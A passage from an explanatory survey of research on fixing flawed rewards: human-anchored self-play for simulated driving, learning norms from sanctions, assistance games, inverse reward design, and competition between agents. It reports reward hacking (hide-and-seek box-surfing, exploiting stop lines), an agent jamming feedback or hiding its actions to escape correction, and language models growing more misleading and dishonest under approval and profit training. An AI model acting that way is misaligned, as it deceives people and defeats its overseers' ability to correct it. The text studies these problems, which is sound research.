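In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) replaced the small anchor with a large model that was trained on Waymo's recordings and took the whole scene as input. They used the swapped form of the divergence and rewarded each action according to the probability the large model gave it. The trained policy scored 0.741 on the Waymo challenge's measure of realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play, 0.716 for the method of Cornelisse and Vinitsky and 0.766 for the best imitation model. It was about 50 times smaller than that model and ran 10 times faster.

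The anchor didn't need to be very good. A policy trained with a much smaller anchor, which scored only 0.636 for realism, still scored 0.732. The reward for likely actions contributed little, and on its own it made the driving less varied. Most of the improvement came from the divergence penalty, which preserves variety because it compares the probabilities of all actions rather than just favouring the most likely one.

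### Half an hour of expert driving

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving the method needs. They called it "spiced" self-play because a small amount of human driving has a large effect. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The cars trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The value of $\lambda$ was 0.075, as in the puddle example.

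The researchers trained anchors on 10 minutes to 30 hours of human driving. They compared the resulting cars with plain self-play and with SMART, an imitation model, in 10,000 new scenes of human replay. They counted a collision as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it.

| Training | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
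|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation model trained on 2,500 times as much data. Using more than 30 minutes made no clear difference to that rate. On its own, the anchor trained on those 30 minutes reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes.

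The improvement looks smaller when the other columns are included. Cars with the half-hour anchor left the road more than twice as often as cars without one. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had found that a stronger penalty sent more cars off the road, and thought the cars were copying some of the anchor's bad actions. The combined rate of at-fault collisions and departures from the road was 2.7% for plain self-play and 2.1% with the anchor. Collisions that were not the car's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, probably because a slower car spends longer in the scene and gets in the way of replayed vehicles that can't brake for it.

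The collisions that remained were less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact would change the car's velocity, a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of at-fault collisions under plain self-play, but in only 2.0% of those under self-play with an anchor.

The anchor also slowed the cars down. Trips averaged 38 steps (3.8 seconds) with plain self-play and 64 steps (6.4 seconds) with an anchor. The goal was the place the recorded driver had reached by the end of a nine-second scene, so the self-taught cars were rushing. Their reward has no term for time, but the learning algorithm discounts later rewards by 1% per step. Driving at a more human pace, and so arriving 26 steps later, therefore reduces a car's discounted reward for arriving by nearly a quarter ($0.99^{26} \approx 0.77$), far more than the car gains from having fewer collisions.

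The slowing down is better evidence of a correction than the fall in collisions, which the reward already penalised. Driving slower reduced the car's reward, and it did so because of the recordings. In videos, the researchers also saw the cars keep longer distances, cut in less and give way at intersections, but they didn't count how often this happened.

Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human driving data, and more data didn't raise it further. The imitation model scored 0.755. It drove more like the recordings on average but crashed more, so realism isn't a measure of good driving. In tests of SPACeR, Chang and colleagues found a case where the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated car went straight on. The simulated car stayed on the road but got a low score because it didn't turn. A car can also score higher by repeating an error in the recording,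 such as a collision that never happened but appears in the data because of sensor noise.

### Maps, partners and human examples

Besides the half hour of driving, these experiments used roads, starting points and destinations from human recordings. These came from up to 50,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or up to 125 hours in total. The scenes show where people were going but not how they drove there, and they are much cheaper to collect than good examples of driving.

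Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of scenes separately from the amount of human driving. The table gives at-fault collisions in human replay for the 200 test scenes in which the car's path crossed other paths most often.

| Scenes used for self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
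| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Practising in 50,000 scenes instead of 10 removed about nine tenths of these collisions, with or without human examples. Adding 30 minutes of human driving removed between a fifth and a half of them. Most of the skill therefore came from practising in many places. But without human examples, the cars had stopped improving by 10,000 scenes, and adding the examples still helped at that point.

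*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* also separated the two sources, by taking them from different cities. The researchers trained an anchor on recordings from Boston, where people drive on the right, and then ran self-play on a map of Singapore, where they drive on the left. The Boston anchor alone reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenes. After self-play, the best versions did so in 87–94%, and realism rose from 0.680 to 0.757–0.770. Self-play on the same map without an anchor reached nearly every goal but was less realistic, mainly because of how the cars accelerated and turned.

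The policy seems to have got local details, such as which side of the road to drive on, from the map, and a human way of moving that was useful in both cities from the anchor. Adding 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore brought only a modest further improvement. The main test filled the road with copies of the same policy, so it doesn't show that a map can replace local drivers. The researchers also adapted a Singapore policy to Pittsburgh, but neither recordings from Singapore nor a street map would show that Pittsburgh drivers turn left early.

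The other source of improvement is practice with partners that react. To measure its effect, Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars only among replayed human drivers. These cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes in human replay, fewer than any of the spiced cars, but in 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. A car can do well among replays by treating other vehicles as obstacles on fixed paths, but that fails when the other car is also waiting to react. Cars trained by self-play with the half-hour anchor had a total collision rate of 0.2% among copies of themselves.

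So self-play was not the best preparation for the test the researchers used in place of people. Its advantage was that its cars could handle both kinds of traffic. The imitation model, which had never trained among its own copies, collided in 6.1% of scenes when it controlled every car.

### Are replayed drivers a good test?

Because replayed drivers can't react, Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their cars among rule-based drivers in the 200 difficult scenes. With 50,000 training scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 3.8% without human examples, 2.8% with 30 minutes of them, 3.6% with 3 hours and 2.2% with 30 hours. With 10,000 training scenes, 30 minutes of examples made no clear difference: the rate was 3.5% with them and 3.2% without.

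The benefit of a small amount of human driving is therefore much less certain when the other drivers react. That may be because rule-based drivers don't share the habits that the anchor teaches, in which case we can learn little from the result about driving among people. Neither test can settle the question, and nobody has tried these cars on a road.

In the difficult scenes, the spiced cars also had no clear advantage over imitation in avoiding collisions. In human replay, the spiced cars with at least 30 minutes of human driving and 50,000 training scenes caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of the difficult scenes, compared with 2.7% for the full imitation model. The spiced cars still completed 93–95% of these scenes without a failure, while the imitation model completed 43%. Some of the collisions were probably unavoidable, because a replayed car cut in too abruptly for anyone to stop.

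### What the recordings leave out

An average over thousands of ordinary scenes is a poor measure of behavior in rare ones. A situation that arises once in ten hours of driving has about a 5% chance of appearing in a given half hour. The anchor can learn from 30 minutes how fast people drive and how much room they leave, since every scene shows both. It probably won't learn what they do when a police officer waves them through a red light. The finding that 30 hours brought little improvement over 30 minutes therefore applies to common habits and may not hold for behavior in rare situations.

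The learner also has to observe whatever the recorded driver was responding to. The cars of Cornelisse and colleagues receive their own state, the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and the shape of the road, but not the colour of traffic lights or any sign of a puddle. If a recorded driver stops at a red light on an empty street, the anchor gets an example of stopping for no visible reason. More recordings of drivers slowing for puddles would make the anchor slow down a little more often everywhere, whether or not there was a puddle.

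Choosing $\lambda$ is also hard, because good driving may differ from the examples too. Suppose the anchor has a return of 10, a real improvement has a return of 12 at a distance of 4 from the anchor, and a policy that games the reward has a return of 20 at a distance of 30. The improvement beats the anchor if $12 - 4\lambda > 10$, so $\lambda$ must be below 0.5. It beats the gaming policy if $12 - 4\lambda > 20 - 30\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be above about 0.31. A value of 0.4 satisfies both conditions. But if the gaming policy is at a distance of only 6, $\lambda$ would have to be both above 4 and below 0.5, which is impossible.

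*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a suitable value in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. For one type of policy, a suitable value existed in every run in one world and in no runs in the other three. For another type, one existed in four or five of the ten runs in two worlds and in no runs in the other two. The penalty compared how often policies visit each situation, not just which actions they choose there. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) had found that such a penalty can prevent reward hacking while allowing the true reward to rise. Whether it can do both evidently depends on how much the reward hacking differs from the safe behaviour. These worlds are far simpler than traffic, but the same problem could arise in driving if an exploit needed only a slight change from ordinary behaviour, such as edging around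 the end of a stop line.

An anchor also can't improve on its examples in ways the reward doesn't measure. Self-play corrected the noisy actions that took cars off the road because the reward included a one-point penalty for leaving it. But if most recorded drivers passed cyclists too closely, the anchor would pull the car towards doing the same, and nothing in the reward would correct that.

Cornelisse and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the trajectories of Waymo's own cars, driven by experts, because these recordings were the cleanest and they couldn't vouch for how well anyone else was driving. This was probably a good choice, but it also determined whose driving would be copied, since the half hour is a sample of careful professionals rather than the public. It also leaves out everyone who wasn't driving. A recording can show that an expert slowed down for the puddle, but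 not what the people in the queue thought of the drivers who didn't.

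## Can approval, punishment and correction by others fill the gaps?

People soaked by a taxi can shout at it or complain to its owner, and other drivers can honk. A learner can use these reactions to find out which behaviour the group punishes and avoid it, or to infer what people want.

In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) give a reason to prefer social pressure to a longer list of rules. An optimiser that obeys explicit rules tends to settle on behaviour they only just allow, like the Tartu cars that drove around the end of a stop line. People who judge behaviour as a whole can object to it even when it breaks no rule.

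### Learning what a group punishes

A sanction is a reward or punishment that one agent gives another for its behaviour. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces simulated agents that learn from every sanction in their group, including those between other agents. Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, every agent receives a record of what the first agent saw and whether it punished. The record counts as disapproval if the agent punished and as approval if it did not.

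Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, $\Psi$, which estimates the probability that the group would punish the behaviour the agent is looking at. The agent then receives an extra reward, $\Omega$, that depends on whether it punishes as the group would:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi \geq 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish.} \end{cases}$$

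In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. The agents got no extra reward for obeying the group's norms, but they had a reason to obey because the others punished them if they didn't.

The researchers tested these agents in two games. In one, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group eats more if everyone plants the same colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them also have an incentive to eat rather than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and it turns grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been working. Agents punish each other by zapping. The first zap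 freezes the target for 25 steps, and another soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

Agents with the classifier agreed on one colour or one kind of pollution more often than agents without it. They also earned more, even after subtracting the reward they lost when punished. Zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how agents used it. Agents that could learn only from the sanctions they themselves saw still did better than agents without a classifier, but the improvement was smaller.

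Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If a few agents happen to plant blue early in training and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn to predict the zapping, and the extra reward leads the other agents to join in. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It helps a group agree on a choice but doesn't ensure that the choice is good.

The zapping in these games contained no information about what people want, like the honking of cars that learn only from one another. But Vinitsky and colleagues point out that people could sanction machines the same way machines sanction one another, for instance by honking or leaving one-star reviews. A shared record of honks could help a car adapt to the customs of a new city. In Pittsburgh, it might show that drivers rarely honk at an early left turn.

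The bandwagon effect could weaken this source of information. Suppose every human driver honks at a car that cuts in, but only one in ten drivers within earshot is human, and the rest are self-driving cars that stay silent. A classifier trained on all these drivers would estimate the probability of a honk at 10%. Since that is below one half, any self-driving car that honked would lose reward, and the cars would keep learning mainly from one another's silence.

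The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves. But a classifier that has stopped learning can't adapt when a norm changes. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots which can't discard outdated norms quickly may help those norms persist.

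### Rules that help nobody

Human groups also enforce rules with no obvious benefit. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if obeying it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it doesn't. Speed limits are important in this sense, while dress codes are silly, even if they mean a lot to the people who follow them.

Their main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine foraging trips. The men used nine of those arrows, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. A machine that learned only what makes an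 arrow fly would break the same rules.

The researchers used a simulation to ask why a group might benefit from silly rules. In each interaction under an important rule, a member gains 1 point if the bystander punishes violations and loses 1 point otherwise. If 60% of members are punishers, staying in the group is worth 0.2 points per interaction on average, and if 40% are, it is worth −0.2. Interactions under silly rules have no such payoff, but members can still learn from them whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount each time they signal that they are punishers.

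This information matters most when members are unsure of one another. In the simulation, a confident member's estimate that 60% of members are punishers has the weight of 50 observations, 30 of punishers and 20 of non-punishers. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers the estimate to 59%. If the member becomes less confident, so that the same 60% estimate has the weight of only two observations, meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 40%, and staying looks like a mistake.

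When members were confident, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many such rules were more likely to collapse. When confidence was low and signalling took little effort, silly rules helped. When nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, about 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 of their original 100 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised, if they survived at all. When the share of punishers had really fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

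Silly rules can also give learners more practice. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a world with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate it, every berry it ate from then on was worth only 1 point. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw anyone who ate it change colour. Anyone who then punished that agent gained 15 points, while the offender lost 35. In other groups, a harmless berry was also taboo.

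Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its effects came too long after eating it. With a taboo on that berry, agents first learned to punish offenders and then to avoid the berry. Groups with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, spent less time poisoned. Once they had learned to punish only offenders, they didn't go back to punishing innocent agents, as some groups with one taboo did. Their total reward was higher only in the middle of training, partly because enforcing the second taboo lowered reward for no direct benefit. The version published two years later, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reports more simply that the extra taboo improved overall returns.

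The agents' reward in this experiment already included the loss from poisoning, so the taboo made that loss easier to learn about but did not correct an incomplete reward. The researchers, not the agents, chose which berry was taboo by programming the world to mark whoever ate it. Similarly, honking could teach a taxi sooner that cutting in leads to crashes, which its reward already counts, but it could teach the taxi about courtesy only if the people honking care about courtesy.

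Sanctions therefore show which rules a group enforces. Those rules may protect people, be arbitrary, or be ones that most of the group would gladly drop. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield describe two mistakes that a machine could make by treating all enforced rules alike. It could expect important rules to vary from place to place as much as silly ones do. It could also assume that people care equally about every rule, which does little harm until it has to break some of them. Suppose a town's drivers honk at anyone who fails to wave thanks, and also at anyone who speeds past a school. A taxi rushing a sick passenger to hospital should stop waving long before it stops driving carefully near the school.

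They also leave for later research the question of what happens if many self-driving cars join human traffic and ignore its silly rules. People might then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce the important ones.

### What is a honk evidence of?

To tell the two kinds of rule apart, a machine has to consider why people punish. Suppose a taxi gives even odds that courtesy matters to people. It believes that if courtesy matters, drivers honk at a car that cuts in with probability 0.8, and that if it doesn't, they honk with probability 0.1. The taxi cuts in and someone honks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that courtesy matters is now

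$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89.$$

If nobody had honked, the same calculation would have given 0.18. The taxi can therefore learn a lot from a single reaction about something its written reward leaves out.

But this depends on the two probabilities, which make up the taxi's model of why people honk. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much punishment has very simple causes. Unfamiliar behaviour makes people uncomfortable and therefore less friendly, and angry people punish more than happy ones, even when an unrelated video caused the anger. Suppose that drivers find a car without a driver unsettling, and would honk at it with probability 0.7 even if they didn't care about courtesy. The table compares what the taxi believes after several honks with what it should believe, treating the honks as independent.

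| Honks in a row | Belief that courtesy matters, with the taxi's model | Belief with the correct model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 53% |
| 2 | 98% | 57% |
| 5 | 99.997% | 66% |

More evidence doesn't fix the model. After five honks the taxi is almost certain, though the evidence leaves a one-in-three chance that it is wrong. Its conclusion may still be right here, but the same mistake can lead to a wrong one. When the taxi slows down for the puddle, the driver behind may honk out of impatience. A taxi that takes every honk as a complaint about discourtesy will conclude that slowing down was rude.

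Vinitsky and colleagues note that drivers honk to warn of danger as well as to punish, and that people can usually tell from the context which is meant. But a honk doesn't identify the act that caused it. People can make a punishment clearer by saying what it is for, and *Punish and Voice* found that punishment increases cooperation more when it comes with such a message.

The people in the queue don't have horns. If the taxi soaks them and none of the ten drivers within earshot honks, the system of Vinitsky and colleagues would record ten approvals. If the taxi slows down and one driver honks, the system would record a disapproval. A taxi trained on such records would learn to drive through the puddle. Sanctions represent the wishes of people who can punish, and the people whom a reward leaves out may also be unable to punish.

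### When both sides want the machine to learn

A driver who honks usually isn't trying to teach the taxi anything. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers someone who is. It defines a game, now often called an assistance game, between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward at each step,

$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the human and the robot. The parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows it, but both know how likely each possible value was at the start, and each sees what the other does. The robot earns more if it learns $\theta$, and so does the human, so the game gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn without a separate reward for either.

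The human may even do worse on purpose in order to teach. Suppose a passenger drives past one shallow puddle, and the taxi then has to drive past nine deep ones. Slowing down always loses 1 point. She values keeping people dry at 0.5 points for the shallow puddle and 3 for each deep one, so the shallow puddle alone isn't worth slowing down for. But if she doesn't slow down, she behaves just like someone who doesn't care. The taxi starts with the assumption that most passengers don't care, so it will then drive through all the deep puddles without slowing down. If she does slow down, she loses half a point, but the taxi learns that she cares and slows down for all nine deep puddles, gaining 2 points each time.

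The taxi also has to recognise that she is teaching. If it assumes that she was driving as she likes best, it will conclude that even shallow puddles are worth a point, and it will slow down for them too often. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that in the solutions to larger games, the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human got more of what they wanted. Their method also made the games much easier to solve and did not assume that the human acts perfectly rationally.

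Real people may not teach this well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a person could find it easier to demonstrate a task as well as possible than to work out which demonstration would teach a robot most. A good teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns.

The game also has only one human, who knows what the reward should be. If that human is the passenger, the taxi learns what she wants. She may not care about the people at the bus stop, so somebody still has to decide whose interests count.

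### The written reward as evidence

To use a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, *Inverse Reward Design* models how the designer chooses what to write. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* gives the model in a form that covers several training scenes $M_1, \dots, M_n$:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left[\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde{w}, M_i})\right].$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ for the weights that capture what they want, and $\xi_{\tilde{w}, M_i}$ for the trajectory that scores best under the written weights in scene $M_i$. A designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces driving they like in those scenes. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. The machine can then use Bayes' rule to infer the wanted weights from the written ones.

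Suppose the designer can either include a penalty for splashing or leave it out, and the taxi starts with a 50% probability that the designer cares about splashing. Slowing down loses 1 point, and soaking people loses 3 points if the designer cares. Let $\beta$ be 1. If none of the training scenes has a puddle, both rewards produce the same driving, so the designer is equally likely to write either. Leaving out the penalty then gives no evidence about whether the designer cares, and the taxi's estimate stays at 50%.

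If one of the scenes has a puddle, a designer who cares is 2 points better off with the penalty and leaves it out with probability $1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$. One who doesn't care is 1 point better off without it and leaves it out with probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$. When the taxi sees that the penalty is missing, its belief that the designer cares falls to $0.12/(0.12+0.73)$, or about 14%.

The same omission should therefore lead to different behaviour. At 50%, driving through a puddle loses an expected 1.5 points and slowing down loses 1, so the taxi slows down. At 14%, driving through loses an expected 0.4 points or so, and the taxi drives on. An ordinary learner would drive through in both cases, because it treats the missing penalty as a penalty of zero.

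The taxi can do this only if its list of possible rewards includes one that penalises splashing. If nobody thought of splashing as something a reward might measure, the taxi can't act on uncertainty about it. Inverse reward design can therefore make up for a weight the designer never considered in some setting, but it can't add a quantity that nobody has defined.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) goes further by letting the machine choose which scenes to show the designer. The machine picks the new scene from which it expects to learn most about $w^*$, the designer writes a reward that works there, and the machine updates its beliefs. In the taxi example, a scene without a puddle would leave the belief at 50% whatever the designer wrote, while a scene with one would lower it to 14% or raise it to about 77%, so the machine would show the scene with the puddle.

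The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among obstacles and cars moving at constant speed. The reward combined six quantities, such as speed and distance from other cars. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards over four rounds, with scenes chosen by the new method, at random or by how crowded they looked. The researchers counted seven kinds of faults, including collisions and leaving the road, and found the fewest with rewards designed using the new method.

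Some of the scenes the experts rated as the worst failures passed all seven checks. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which no check counted as a fault. Expert ratings have an advantage over searching for crashes here, because the experts could object to something nobody had defined in advance. When a designer responds by adding a new quantity to the reward, the method reinterprets all the earlier rewards.

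In this experiment, the other cars helped create revealing scenes, but the experts supplied the correction. The method varied only the positions of cars and obstacles, so it could not have generated a question about a puddle.

### Rewards that change with feedback

The designer could also let the reward keep changing after the machine is in use. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They want rewards to come from measurable results, which they call grounded signals, rather than from experts who judge an action before anyone knows how it turns out. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess. A report from someone the taxi soaked would be a grounded signal.

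They propose that a neural network should choose and combine these signals to suit each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user says how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. One can write this as two nested problems:

$$\max_{w}\; F(\pi_w), \qquad \text{where } \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \sum_k w_k\, x_{k,t}\Big].$$

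The agent finds the policy $\pi_w$ that maximises the weighted signals $x_k$, and the outer process looks for the weights $w$ that lead to the best feedback $F$. The agent can practise extensively between pieces of feedback, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning.

Silver and Sutton argue that a wrong reward is less dangerous if people can correct it by trial and error. If an agent were making too many paperclips, its reward would change in response to people's concern before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another when someone games the system, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

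This resembles the advice to keep changing a proxy as the agent's behaviour changes, which works in theory if the designer can tell when to stop. Silver and Sutton replace the designer's measurements with people's satisfaction. That is much easier to collect, but the agent can also influence it.

Suppose the taxi's reward subtracts 1 point per second and 5 points per complaint, and slowing down to avoid a splash takes one second. During the day, 30% of splashes lead to a complaint, so the taxi loses 1.5 points per splash on average and learns to slow down. At night, when few people can read the number plate, only 2% do, so it loses 0.1 points per splash and drives through. The penalty would have to exceed 50 points to make the taxi slow down at night too. The taxi would then delay itself by up to 50 seconds to prevent a single complaint, and it might learn to avoid people who complain a lot.

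Byrnes, who researches the motivations of such agents, makes a broader objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for positive feedback could force people to give it, and one rewarded for fewer signs of distress could change the people. The outer process can search a very large set of rewards by combining 100 signals, but that doesn't help if every reward in the set has this fault. Byrnes expects all of them to lead to dangerous behaviour in a sufficiently capable agent.

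Byrnes also argues that an agent can understand distress without wanting to prevent it. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns what he wants, but that doesn't give them a reason to help him get it. The apple-collecting agent, for example, learned to predict human anger and used the prediction to time its electric fence. Byrnes thinks that most people have reasons to help because of innate social drives, and that nobody yet knows how to write those drives into a reward.

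Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that designers can currently fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off and changing its reward, and expects this to keep working for a while, until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it is doing. A taxi that can't plan in this way could still benefit from Silver and Sutton's scheme, as long as the signals included information about splashing and the people at the bus stop could give feedback.

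The objection is harder to answer for more capable agents. Byrnes supports his claim that every reward in the set is bad with examples, not a proof. But Silver and Sutton only outline their scheme and don't write down a reward that anyone could check for such faults. In the motorway experiments, larger networks found exploits that smaller ones had missed, which suggests that success with today's agents is weak evidence about later ones.

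A machine's incentive to block feedback depends on whether it treats the feedback as a reward or as evidence. Suppose the taxi could jam the horns of nearby cars before it cuts in. If it loses a point for every honk, jamming the horns raises its score. If it uses honks to learn what people want, jamming them gains it nothing, because the drivers will be silent whether or not courtesy matters. Its belief that courtesy matters stays at 50%, and it loses a chance to find out.

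This protection also depends on the taxi's model of people. If the model doesn't account for the jamming, the taxi will take the silence at face value and lower its belief to 18%. It will then cut in more often, mistakenly believing that nobody minds.

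## Does competition between agents correct a bad objective or worsen it?

Competition can expose bad behaviour or spread it, depending on who picks the winner and what they look for. For example, a taxi that jams other drivers' horns keeps its owner from learning that those drivers object to how it drives. A rival firm could gain by reporting the jamming or by jamming horns itself.

### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

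In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained small teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated area with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider gained 1 point if no seeker could see any hider, and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers got the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move, and neither team earned points for touching the objects.

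At first the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, they learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp. The hiders soon learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the area before building, and the researchers expected progress to stop there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box as well.

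Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says it didn't know the environment supported some of these strategies.

The agents learned nothing about which strategies the designers had intended. Seekers could turn a loss into a win by climbing a ramp or by riding a box. The hiders countered the ordinary use of ramps, and later box-riding, because each made them lose. Some hiders also fled the play area behind boxes. The designers, not the seekers, set the 10-point penalty for going too far outside.

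In another version, the hiders had to protect food, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build large forts around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and walled them in.

An opponent therefore corrects an exploit only if the exploit makes the opponent lose. Two taxis competing for the same fares might learn to block each other's shortcuts. But neither loses anything when the other soaks people waiting in a queue, so neither has a reason to prevent it.

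### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied contests in which an audience picks the winner. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another language model played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose between two versions of a message. The writing model then trained on the version most of them preferred. In one variant, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

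The table shows the results for that variant. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. Another model checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
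| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models.

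Some of these increases are very small. Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches in 1,024, and the checking model gave identical counts before and after training in two of its three runs. The strongest result is Qwen's on social media, with about 32 more misleading posts in 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs some gains with increases from a different model or training method, so the table matches them more reliably.

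The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographics. Training again raised the win rates, but the harms were less consistent. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misleading sales claims rose by 18% and populism by 19%, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Real people, like the simulated customers, favoured the trained Llama's product descriptions, picking them in 56% of 925 choices.

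The audience saw only the messages, so a simulated customer had no way to discover that the silicone was invented, and the writers could not point out each other's lies. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. A monopolist that trained its advertising on customers' approval would have much the same incentive to invent claims, so the experiment is better evidence about training for approval than about competition.

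### Rivals who bargain

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies rivals that deal with each other directly. Two language models, a buyer and a seller, haggle over something like a bag of rice. If the buyer would pay up to $2 and the seller would accept as little as $1, any price in between benefits both, and if they fail to agree, they miss out on a combined gain of $1.

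Before any extra training, models that knew both sides' price limits usually misled the other side or held back information, yet the less informed side got the larger share. Reinforcement learning on profit then made the models better at bargaining and less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, competition between them favoured sellers and reduced the two sides' combined gain from trade below that of the untrained models.

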